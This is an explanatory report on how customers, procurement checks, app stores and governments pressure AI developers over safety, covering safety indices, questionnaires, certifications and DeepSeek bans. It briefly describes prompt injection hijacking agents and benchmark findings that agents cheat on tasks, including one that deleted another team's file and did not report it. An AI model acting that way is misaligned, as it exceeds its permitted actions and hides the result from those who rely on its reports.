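# Customer, procurement and government pressure on AI developers with weak safety records

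## How buyers can press an AI developer, and when the pressure fails

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, trains AI models and offers them to others. It depends on customers to pay for the models, app stores to carry its apps, cloud companies to run its software, and insurers to cover part of the loss when something goes wrong. Any of them can turn away a developer whose models are dangerous or unreliable. Market discipline is the pressure this possibility puts on the developer's conduct. It matters most where the law requires little, because lost business is then the main risk of skipping safety work.

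### Who can refuse whom

At the end of 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their challengers compete on price, openness or fewer restrictions. Most of the well-known challengers are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud), but Mistral is French and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is American.

A company that buys AI can write safety terms into its contract or buy from another developer. A government can do both, usually with a bigger budget, and can also impose a device ban, which forbids an app or model on government-owned devices or systems. Many governments have imposed such bans on DeepSeek.

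App stores and cloud hosts can limit a developer's access to other customers, while a single customer who leaves withdraws only its own payments. Apple or Google can cut a developer off from millions of phone users by removing its app. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and offer other firms' models on it, and the website Hugging Face distributes models for download. Insurers can press developers indirectly, by charging businesses more for using a risky model or refusing to cover the losses it causes.

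### Four different objections

People who call an AI product "unsafe" may be making any of four complaints, and a developer would have to respond to each differently.

Model safety is how well a model resists harmful use and avoids harmful behaviour of its own, wherever it runs. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested the safety of 15 models by giving them dangerous requests, such as help with a scam. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026).

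Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who break into a system or hijack it. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can be hijacked through "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The security startup Gray Swan put the chance of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3% over 15 different attacks, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Prompt injection is also a model safety problem, since the weakness lies partly in the model itself.

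Objections to data handling concern where users' data goes, who can read it and under which country's law. A chat app that stores conversations on servers in China raises these objections even if its model refuses every dangerous request. Objections to national origin depend only on the developer's country, so a rule that bars all models from Chinese companies applies whatever the test results and wherever the model runs.

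Buyers can't reliably predict a model's result on a safety test from its country of origin or from its result on a different test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went along with dangerous requests in only 8.4% of Arena's runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15 models and about a fifth of the rate for MiniMax's model, though both companies are Chinese. But Kimi was also the second most vulnerable to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, at 64.7%.

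### Hosted services and open weights

Which of these objections apply depends on how the model reaches its users. With a hosted service, people use the model through an app or programming interface, and it runs on servers owned by the developer or another company. The company running the servers receives the data and can filter dangerous requests before they reach the model, watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts.

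Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds, and run the model without the developer's servers. A bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines sends no data to China, so the objection about data handling largely no longer applies. The model still behaves as it was trained to, and remains vulnerable to prompt injection unless the bank adds its own defences. It comes without the developer's filters, and a user with some skill can retrain it to refuse less. The developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

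Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said in an interview that InternetUA relays that an organisation hosting an open-weight model for its own staff wants to know that reasonable behaviour is built in by default. In a middle case, an American cloud company can host a Chinese open-weight model and sell access to it. The customer then has a hosted service with whatever filters the cloud company has added, and the Chinese developer never sees the conversations.

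### What counts as a weak safety record

A developer has a weak safety record if its models do poorly in tests of misuse or misbehaviour, if it has not published the safety documents its peers publish, or if harmful incidents keep happening. Buyers no longer have to gather all of this evidence themselves.

The broadest public measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The July edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and assigned letter grades, which the institute averaged. The table gives the overall result and the grade for "current harms", a domain that includes safety benchmarks, incidents, user privacy and military use.

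| Developer | Home country | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

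The three failing companies come from three different regions. On current harms, two of the Chinese developers did better than Meta. The Chinese developers' overall results are low largely because of paperwork and governance. None of the three Chinese developers has published a safety framework, which states the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI has published one, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team behind it.

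The grades assess companies, so a buyer should not read them as test results for a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. Some indicators reward openness itself, such as answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

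Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, is more useful for judging particular models. It holds reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, and it keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Across 25 such scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

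Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the company's fast and cheap models, cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8% of runs. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and Google's newer and larger Gemini 4 Neon did so in 8.0%. A buyer who trusts a leading firm's name and picks its cheapest model may therefore get a less reliable agent than a challenger would have supplied.

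These numbers are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Large gaps between scores are more trustworthy than the order of neighbouring entries. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index to help people choose a model. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without added filters, so an open-weight model's score is close to a worst case. The same model could do better on a host that adds its own filters.

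Arena tested only open-weight models. It ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each per model in a sealed environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. A buyer testing a model alone therefore learns rather little from a single refusal.

### Why buyers do not pay for what they cannot check

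Before December 2026 a typical corporate buyer had little independent data on AI safety, and most of the public data came from the developers. Economists have studied such markets for half a century. The standard work is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after an American term for bad used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a share of that year's economics prize, called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

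In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold, since every sale would leave both sides better off. But only the owners know each car's quality. If the market price is 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them too. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than it costs, so nobody trades.

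The market for AI has not collapsed. Buyers can see whether a model writes good code, how fast it is and what it costs, and they pay for that. They cannot see how safe it is, so the price does not reward safety. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards has to sell at about the same price as a rival that spends nothing, which puts it under pressure to stop. The problem is in one respect harder than in Akerlof's used-car market, because the owner of a bad car knows that it is bad, while a developer may be unaware of much of what its own model will do.

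Reputation is one way to keep a seller honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when it is enough. In their account, a seller can always save money by secretly cutting quality, but buyers stop coming back once they notice. The seller stays honest if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the saving, and that profit depends on a price above cost.

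Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 million a year because its good reputation lets it charge more. At an interest rate of 10%, that income stream is worth $100 million today, so the developer would be foolish to risk it for a one-time saving of $30 million from skimping on safety. If price competition cuts the extra profit to $2 million a year, the stream is worth only $20 million, which is less than the developer would save by skimping.

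Reputation may not restrain challengers that compete on price, because they have little extra profit to lose. Klein and Leffler also assumed that buyers find out about bad quality after they buy. That is reasonable when an agent deletes the wrong files, but much less so when a model gives a stranger advice on poisons, because the stranger will not complain and the model's other customers will not hear of it.

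### Four conditions and a formula

Market discipline therefore needs four things to hold at once. The buyer has to be able to see the weakness, has to care about it, has to be able to switch to something else, and has to matter to the developer's income. A simple inequality puts them together. Losing customers gives a developer a reason to pay for safety work if

s × d × q × R > C

where

- R is the developer's yearly revenue;
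- s is the share of that revenue that comes from buyers with safety requirements;
- d is the chance that these buyers notice a weakness;
- q is the chance that they leave once they have noticed;
- C is the yearly cost of the safety work that would remove the weakness.

The revenue a developer can expect to lose in a year if it does nothing depends on how much comes from buyers with safety requirements, how likely they are to notice a weakness, and how likely they are to leave if they do. Suppose a hypothetical challenger has revenue of $500 million, a fifth of it from such buyers. If they have a 30% chance of noticing a weakness and then a 20% chance of leaving, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $6 million. A safety programme that costs $20 million a year would cost more than the revenue it protects. If the chance of noticing rises to 90% and the chance of leaving to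 80%, the expected loss is $72 million, more than three times the cost of the programme.

Because the terms are multiplied, one low term can keep the result low even when the others are high. Public test results might raise d to 90%, but if buyers remain reluctant to move and q stays at 20%, the revenue at risk is $18 million, slightly too little for the pressure to work. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. The tracker raises d, but the race also depends on buyers acting on what they read.

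Whether they do depends partly on who gets hurt. A company has a direct interest in agents that do not cheat on its tasks or leak its files to an attacker. It has much less interest in whether the model would help somebody else build a weapon, since that harm falls on outsiders. For the most serious kinds of misuse, s may be small however good the tests are, unless the buyer is a government or fears being sued. Moving to another model can be quick, but a firm that has built its software around one supplier may have a lot to rework. It may also find nothing much better to move to, since the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index is a C+.

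The inequality leaves out some factors that strengthen the case for safeguards and others that weaken it. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the developer no longer pays to serve the customers who left. But if a customer stays away for several years, the developer loses more than one year's payments. Safeguards can also drive away people who came for a model with fewer restrictions, and these are some challengers' core customers. The inequality also applies to an app store if s stands for the revenue that passes through the store. If a store carries 30% of the invented challenger's revenue and has a one-in-five chance of noticing a problem and removing the app, the expected revenue loss from that store alone is $30 million.

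Buyers have little financial leverage over a developer that gives its weights away, because hardly any of their money goes to the developer. A bank that downloads the model pays the developer nothing, and a bank that rents it from a cloud company usually pays the cloud company. Suppose that organisations spend $500 million a year on running the model but only $10 million of this reaches the developer, through its own hosted service. Even with the favourable values, a 90% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of leaving, the sum at risk is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $1.44 million. The exceptions are developers that use free weights to draw customers to something they sell, such as cloud computing or a paid version of the model. For them, R is the revenue from that other product, which can be large.

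### The lifting test

The argument so far holds only if safety work would bring the customers back, which it often would not. The official reason for a measure is a poor guide to this, because "security" can cover all four of the objections described above. A better guide is the lifting test, which means asking what the developer would have to change for the measure to end, whether its safeguards, its data handling, its ownership, or its model's outputs on political matters.

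Suppose a city government bans a chatbot called Larkspur from its staff's phones, citing "unsafe AI" in its press release. Larkspur's developer is foreign and stores all conversations in its home country. The developer spends $20 million on safeguards and its test results improve sharply, but the ban stays. A year later, the developer moves the city's data to local servers under local law, and the city lifts the ban without testing the model. The ban was about data handling, and the safeguards did nothing to end it. If the city had instead kept the ban until the developer found a local owner, the ban would have been about national origin. In either case, the ban gives the developer no commercial reason to make the model safer, and it could even divert money from safety work by making the servers or the sale more urgent.

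A city that bans a developer's products might require both local servers and a passing score on a misuse test, so safeguards would be necessary but not enough to end the ban. If the written rule does not say how the ban can end, the developer cannot tell which change would count and has little reason to start with the expensive one.

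## What company buyers ask of AI developers

Large companies usually run several checks on an AI supplier before they pay. After an employee asks for a tool, a security or supplier-risk team sends the developer a questionnaire, and lawyers negotiate a contract. The company repeats some of the checks later. The buyer could notice an unsafe model at each step, but only if someone asks about the model's behaviour.

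### From questionnaire to renewal

FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, has published one of the clearest procedures for assessing generative AI vendors. Staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms contributed to its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), which comes with a spreadsheet.

A bank's risk manager scores the planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use itself, how closely the tool will be tied into the business, confidential data, resilience if the tool fails, and exposure. The highest score determines which of three questionnaires the developer gets, so a chatbot that scores 3 on resilience and 1 in the other areas still gets the longest. The shortest, for research or educational use, covers topics such as data privacy, security and which underlying model the product uses. The middle one adds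 questions about legal issues, how the developer validates the model, and content moderation. The longest adds data retention, logs and how changes are handled. The risk manager can also send questions to the colleagues who want the tool.

The answers don't produce a risk rating. Each bank rates the vendor by its own method, so the same answers could satisfy one bank and deter another.

Universities can assess vendors with a shared form, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). The current version has 321 questions, including 69 in a privacy section and 32 about AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025) by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these reviews. The AI questions appear only if the vendor uses AI or plans to within 12 months, and a vendor that answers "no" to one has to explain what it does instead. A university can mark some requirements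 as non-negotiable. More than 250 institutions use the form, and the University of Massachusetts requires it from every supplier of AI products.

Companies in any industry can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The developer assesses itself and supplies evidence for its answers. The questions are based on 243 controls in 18 areas, including model security.

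The table sorts typical topics from the banks' and universities' forms by the kind of risk they address.

| Concern | What buyers want to know | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Whether the developer trains on users' inputs, how long it keeps data, whether it can remove sensitive data from training sets | FS-ISAC, SaltyCloud |
| Security | Who can reach the training data, how the developer guards against poisoned data, what access the model has to other software | SaltyCloud |
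| Reliability | How the developer validates the model and manages changes to it | FS-ISAC |
| Legal cover | Which regulations apply, which other suppliers are involved, whether the developer has licences for its training data | FS-ISAC, SaltyCloud |
| Model safety | Whether the developer moderates content and detects harmful inputs, whether a person approves high-impact actions, how quickly someone can switch the AI off | FS-ISAC, SaltyCloud |

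The forms therefore cover model safety, but mostly through questions about procedures. SaltyCloud's list of topics doesn't include a model's score on a test of misuse. A developer could truthfully describe a filter for harmful inputs and a procedure for human approval, and still sell an agent that cheats in half its runs. The developer also fills in the form itself, so the buyer, much like Akerlof's used-car buyer, has to rely on a seller who knows more about the product.

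The *Third-Party AI Risk Questionnaire* (2026), a checklist for banks and their suppliers, warns that standard supplier questionnaires leave out questions about reliability, such as how often a model invents facts, whether its performance drifts over time, and whether the vendor will announce a change of model. Banks have a particular reason to ask these questions because US supervisors hold them responsible for the models they use, even when a vendor runs them.

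Lawyers then write some of the developer's answers into the contract as duties. A typical contract covers what the developer may do with the customer's data, how available the service must be and how much either side can claim from the other. The large developers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Liability caps can leave the customer with most of the loss when a model fails. For example, if a firm pays $200,000 a year under a contract that caps claims at one year's fees, and an agent destroys files worth $3 million, the firm recovers at most $200,000.

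Most of the explicit safety duties in contracts between AI developers and company buyers fall on the buyer, who promises not to use the model for weapons, fraud and other prohibited purposes. A buyer could also ask the developer to guarantee a minimum result on an independent safety test, or ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if a new version does worse.

FS-ISAC advises banks to copy their last assessment at renewal, update it and file the new version. Each bank decides how often to reassess. A yearly review can easily miss a change of model, since developers now replace models within months. Customers who buy through a cloud company may also rely on that company's vetting and do less of their own.

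### What the certificates cover

Questionnaires take a long time to check, so reviewers look for an outside auditor's work. Rocketdocs, which sells software for answering questionnaires, lists a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 security certificate or a recent penetration test as independent evidence for a HECVAT review.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The auditor always examines security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means that a system processes data completely and accurately. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, for example by picking a sample of former employees and checking that the company closed their accounts. The auditor doesn't test how an AI model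 responds to harmful requests, such as a request for help with a scam.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more relevant because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the organisation has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. But the organisation decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose a developer finds that its model helps with fraud in 40% of tests, records the risk, puts a manager in charge of it and accepts it. The standard sets no maximum for that rate, so an auditor would look at whether the developer had followed a sound procedure.

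Both documents are useful for what they examine, since a developer with no working access controls could leak its customers' files however well its model behaves. But a buyer can't infer model safety from either. In 2025 xAI told customers in its developer documentation that it was SOC 2 Type II compliant, but it received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. AIUC-1, a newer insurance-linked standard for AI agents, does call for tests of the agent itself.

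### What buyers say they care about

*The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the polling company Morning Consult, is the largest recent survey. On July 21–24, 2026, the company asked 3,003 American managers, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees, to rate the importance of 12 factors in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Among managers at these largest companies, 78% called accuracy and quality "very important", 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73% said the same of legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth, at 52%.

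Morning Consult's account of the results gives no separate figure for model safety. Some respondents may have had it in mind when they ticked "security" or "risk", but nobody can tell how many, because a manager worried about leaked files could give the same answer as one worried about an agent that hides its mistakes.

Futurum, an analyst firm that advises technology companies, found a similar result for how buyers choose AI vendors. Expertise, at 52%, was effectively tied with data handling and privacy, at 51%. Price came third at 45%.

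*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The sample was not random, and the paper discloses that the firm invests in OpenAI. 65% of companies preferred products from established suppliers where available, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with existing systems. This preference puts challengers at a disadvantage whether or not they are safe. Over a third of companies preferred closed models to open ones, partly because of data security and the pace at which closed models improve.

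The surveys also suggest that buyers can switch developers. In Morning Consult's sample, 36% of the largest companies said they might replace a primary platform within a year, and Wang and colleagues found that 81% of companies already used or tested models from three or more families. Technical barriers therefore need not make buyers unlikely to leave once they notice a weakness, although Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising.

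Companies' spending is a useful check on what their managers say. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, publishes figures on its customers' AI spending. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp economist Ara Kharazian describes businesses that set cheaper models as the company-wide default. The most capable models' share of use peaked at 53% in August 2026, then fell to 45%. Cost seems to matter more in daily use than its eighth place in the survey suggests, perhaps because senior managers choose the supplier and budget holders later choose the model.

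A buyer's choice among a supplier's models can affect safety, since the cheapest model may be much less reliable than the best. A company that vets a supplier once and then moves its staff to the supplier's cheapest model may be using a model its reviewers never considered.

### Why companies blocked DeepSeek

Companies can also refuse a developer outside the purchasing process by blocking its website. The best-known case began in late January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's download chart. Use of DeepSeek among customers of Netskope, a network security company, rose by 1,052% in 48 hours. By the end of the month, 52% of Netskope's customers were blocking the site entirely, and about 70% of customers of Armis, another security company, had asked for blocks (Claims Journal, 2025).

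Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Unveiled* gives a lower figure, a "block rate" of 26% from January 1 to February 10. Part of the difference may come from the dates, since few companies had reason to block DeepSeek in early January. The block rate may also count attempted connections instead of companies. All three firms sell security tools and benefit from alarm about new apps. Their customers are probably also more cautious than most companies, so none of the figures is a good estimate for business as a whole.

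The blocks lasted in Australia, at least. Almost 70% of Netskope's surveyed customers there had banned DeepSeek, according to data through July 2025 (Information Age, 2025).

Companies mainly cited DeepSeek's data handling. Nadir Izrael, Armis' chief technology officer, said the biggest concern was that data might leak to the Chinese government. DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it collected chat history, uploaded files and keystrokes, stored data in China and might share it with the authorities. Researchers at the company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with some users' chats in it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.

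Companies were also concerned about DeepSeek's Chinese origin. Ray Canzanese, Netskope's director of threat research, told Information Age that companies considered China's legal and political environment too risky for sharing any data, especially when they had many alternatives. DeepSeek had arrived late in a crowded market, so companies gave up little by blocking it. Canzanese also had no doubt that government decisions had influenced those of companies.

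Neither Izrael nor Canzanese cited the model's behaviour as a reason for blocking DeepSeek. Security researchers warned at the time that DeepSeek had weaker guardrails and could help criminals write phishing emails. But that danger falls mainly on outsiders, and a company doesn't reduce it by blocking DeepSeek for its own staff.

Better safeguards would not have ended most of these blocks on DeepSeek. Moving the data out of China might have ended some of them, and companies could arrange that themselves because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. A small but growing share of American businesses now pay for platforms that offer open-weight models.

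About a third of Netskope's Australian customers had banned Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the figures don't show that they banned it because of what it wrote. Most of the data came from before July 2025, when Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts. A similar share of customers had banned Reverso, a French translation app, and ZeroGPT, which detects AI-written text. Canzanese said that businesses often blocked such apps over questionable data handling or a lack of transparency about the model.

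### Does safety win business customers?

Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a developer that takes safety seriously builds models as good as anyone's, customers choose them, and rivals copy its safety practices to keep up. The argument depends on customers rewarding safety and rivals responding by becoming safer.

Anthropic's sales fit the first claim well. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 19.5% of the businesses in its data paid for Anthropic's products in January 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier, while 35.9% paid for OpenAI's. Anthropic was ahead by April, at 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and in August it led by 43.8% to 39.8%. Part of this growth came after February, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused to allow their use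 for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Business customers as a group were evidently not deterred, and some may have liked the refusal.

Companies also have a direct reason to pay for agents that don't cheat on their work. OpenAI and Anthropic did best on this in Gray Swan's tests, and they are also the top two developers in Ramp's figures.

But the same two companies also make some of the most capable models, so the match is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute Anthropic's gains to capability. Executives in their survey consistently said they adopted its models for software development and data analysis, where Anthropic leads, because the models were improving rapidly. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its best models at the time, and far fewer used its older, cheaper ones. A customer drawn mainly by the company's safety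 reputation would have had less reason to choose the newest model. Wang and colleagues' firm is an investor in OpenAI, so it has no obvious motive to overstate the quality of a competitor's models.

The timing supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic's share was growing fast before the dispute in February. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, a third explanation that has little to do with safety.

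The size of the lead depends on the data source. Among the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey, 20% had approved or used Anthropic's Claude, compared with 73% for Microsoft Copilot. Ramp counts payments by its own customers, so it misses AI bundled with other software. Its January figure for Google was 4.5% of businesses, while Morning Consult's figure for Gemini was 55% of businesses of all sizes.

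Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own recent standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practice. If he is right, customers reacted to a loss of quality within months, and any loyalty Anthropic had earned through safety did not fully make up for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's stock-market filing also warns that its dispute with the government could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

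The second claim, that rivals respond, is harder to establish. Other leading developers did publish safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that pressure from regulators could have led them all to the same idea. Anthropic seems to doubt that the market will reward every safety measure. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in the Pacing the Frontier proposal only if the whole industry does. If it expected customers to pay for those steps, it would have less need to wait for its rivals.

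Customers have also resisted a safety measure. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. The rule, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, applied even to organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons for the weak quarter.

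On September 1, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). It had worked with more than 100 customers, including banks and hospitals, on a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls and still lets Anthropic detect misuse. By November 23, business customers could keep the records on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

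Buyers' objections about data handling apparently led Anthropic to change its conduct within three months. The final design may be better for both privacy and safety, since customers can accept monitoring that they would otherwise have refused. But until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers return to zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, its most capable models on general sale. During those months, it went without stored records from those customers, though it had described such records as part of its safety work.

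## Government bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Governments began restricting DeepSeek in late January 2025, when many companies were also blocking it. Most of these governments banned it from official phones and computers. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further and ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products built on its models.

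### The device bans of 2025

The US Navy, one of the first to act, told personnel in an email on January 24, 2025, not to use DeepSeek for work or in private, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage". Texas and NASA followed a week later. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes the bans that Texas, New York and Virginia imposed within two weeks of each other. Tennessee later took a similar step, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The Commerce Department also banned DeepSeek, though Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, relies on media reports for the date.

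| Date | Issuer | What the measure covers | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 24, 2025 | US Navy | Any use by personnel | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| January 29, 2025 | India's finance ministry | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools on office devices | Confidentiality of government data |
| January 31, 2025 | Texas | The app on state devices, along with other Chinese apps | Data harvesting and infiltration by the Chinese Communist Party |
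| January 31, 2025 | NASA | DeepSeek's products and services on agency devices and networks, or with agency data | Servers outside the US, national security, privacy |
| February 3, 2025 | Taiwan's cabinet | Use of DeepSeek in government departments | Information security, data reaching China |
| February 4, 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems | "Unacceptable" security risk |
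| February 2025 | South Korean ministries | Access from government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| February 10, 2025 | New York | The app on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| February 11, 2025 | Virginia | The app on state devices and networks | Security of the state and its citizens |
| March 18, 2025 | US Commerce Department | DeepSeek on government devices | Safety of the department's information systems |
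| July 9, 2025 | Czech government | Apps, websites and programming interface, but not models run locally | Weak data protection, Chinese law |
| July 24, 2026 | DHS | All DeepSeek products, and third-party products built with them | Data reaching China, Chinese law, possible malware, flaws in the iPhone app |

A ban on an app does not stop an agency from downloading and running the open-weight model behind it on its own server. NASA and Australia used the word "products", which might include the downloaded weights, but neither said whether it does. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning, the basis for the government's ban, explicitly exempts open-weight models that run locally and do not contact DeepSeek's servers.

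Most governments cited data handling, and many also mentioned China. Texas governor Greg Abbott spoke of "data-harvesting AI" and of espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. India's finance ministry was an exception. It put ChatGPT and DeepSeek under the same rule, objecting to staff sending official documents to any outside AI service. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, also said his government's approach did not depend on country of origin, although the Australian direction names only DeepSeek.

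New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also objected to censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or follows the Chinese government's line on them. This objection is to how the model behaves on political subjects, which is different from the complaint that a model helps people commit crimes.

None of the governments that banned DeepSeek did so because it complied with dangerous requests. Taiwan came closest to raising this concern. In November 2025, its National Security Bureau reported on tests of five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, and warned the public that the chatbots could produce code for cyberattacks and collect too much data. But Taiwan's cabinet had banned DeepSeek from government departments nine months earlier, citing information security.

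The device bans probably lost DeepSeek very few sales, because its chat app is free and civil servants had only just discovered it. The bans are more likely to have hurt DeepSeek by influencing companies. Ray Canzanese of Netskope thought this influence was considerable.

### How the US civilian order came about

At the start of 2026, whether an American civil servant could use DeepSeek still depended on the agency. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 had created a way to apply a ban to all civilian agencies at once.

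The Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, hide an unwanted function in it, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on users or disrupt their work. A model that its developer had secretly trained to write faulty code for American agencies would fit this definition, but one that readily explains how to run a scam fits much less well, because nobody has turned it against the agency that bought it. Officials relying on the Act are therefore led to focus on data handling and sabotage before they have looked at a particular model.

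An order goes through four steps:

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments and intelligence agencies, examines a supplier and recommends an order. The council does not publish its recommendations, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.
2. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond unless the council grants an extension.
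3. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. They can act at any time after the response period closes.
4. The government publishes the order. The supplier can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of being notified.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first such order in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The Act can therefore apply to suppliers from countries friendly to the United States.

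Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, after reviewing a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and related evidence, according to the public notice. The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), required agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to remove them from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies also had to remove DeepSeek products from their systems at once or seek an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence, over which two other officials have authority.

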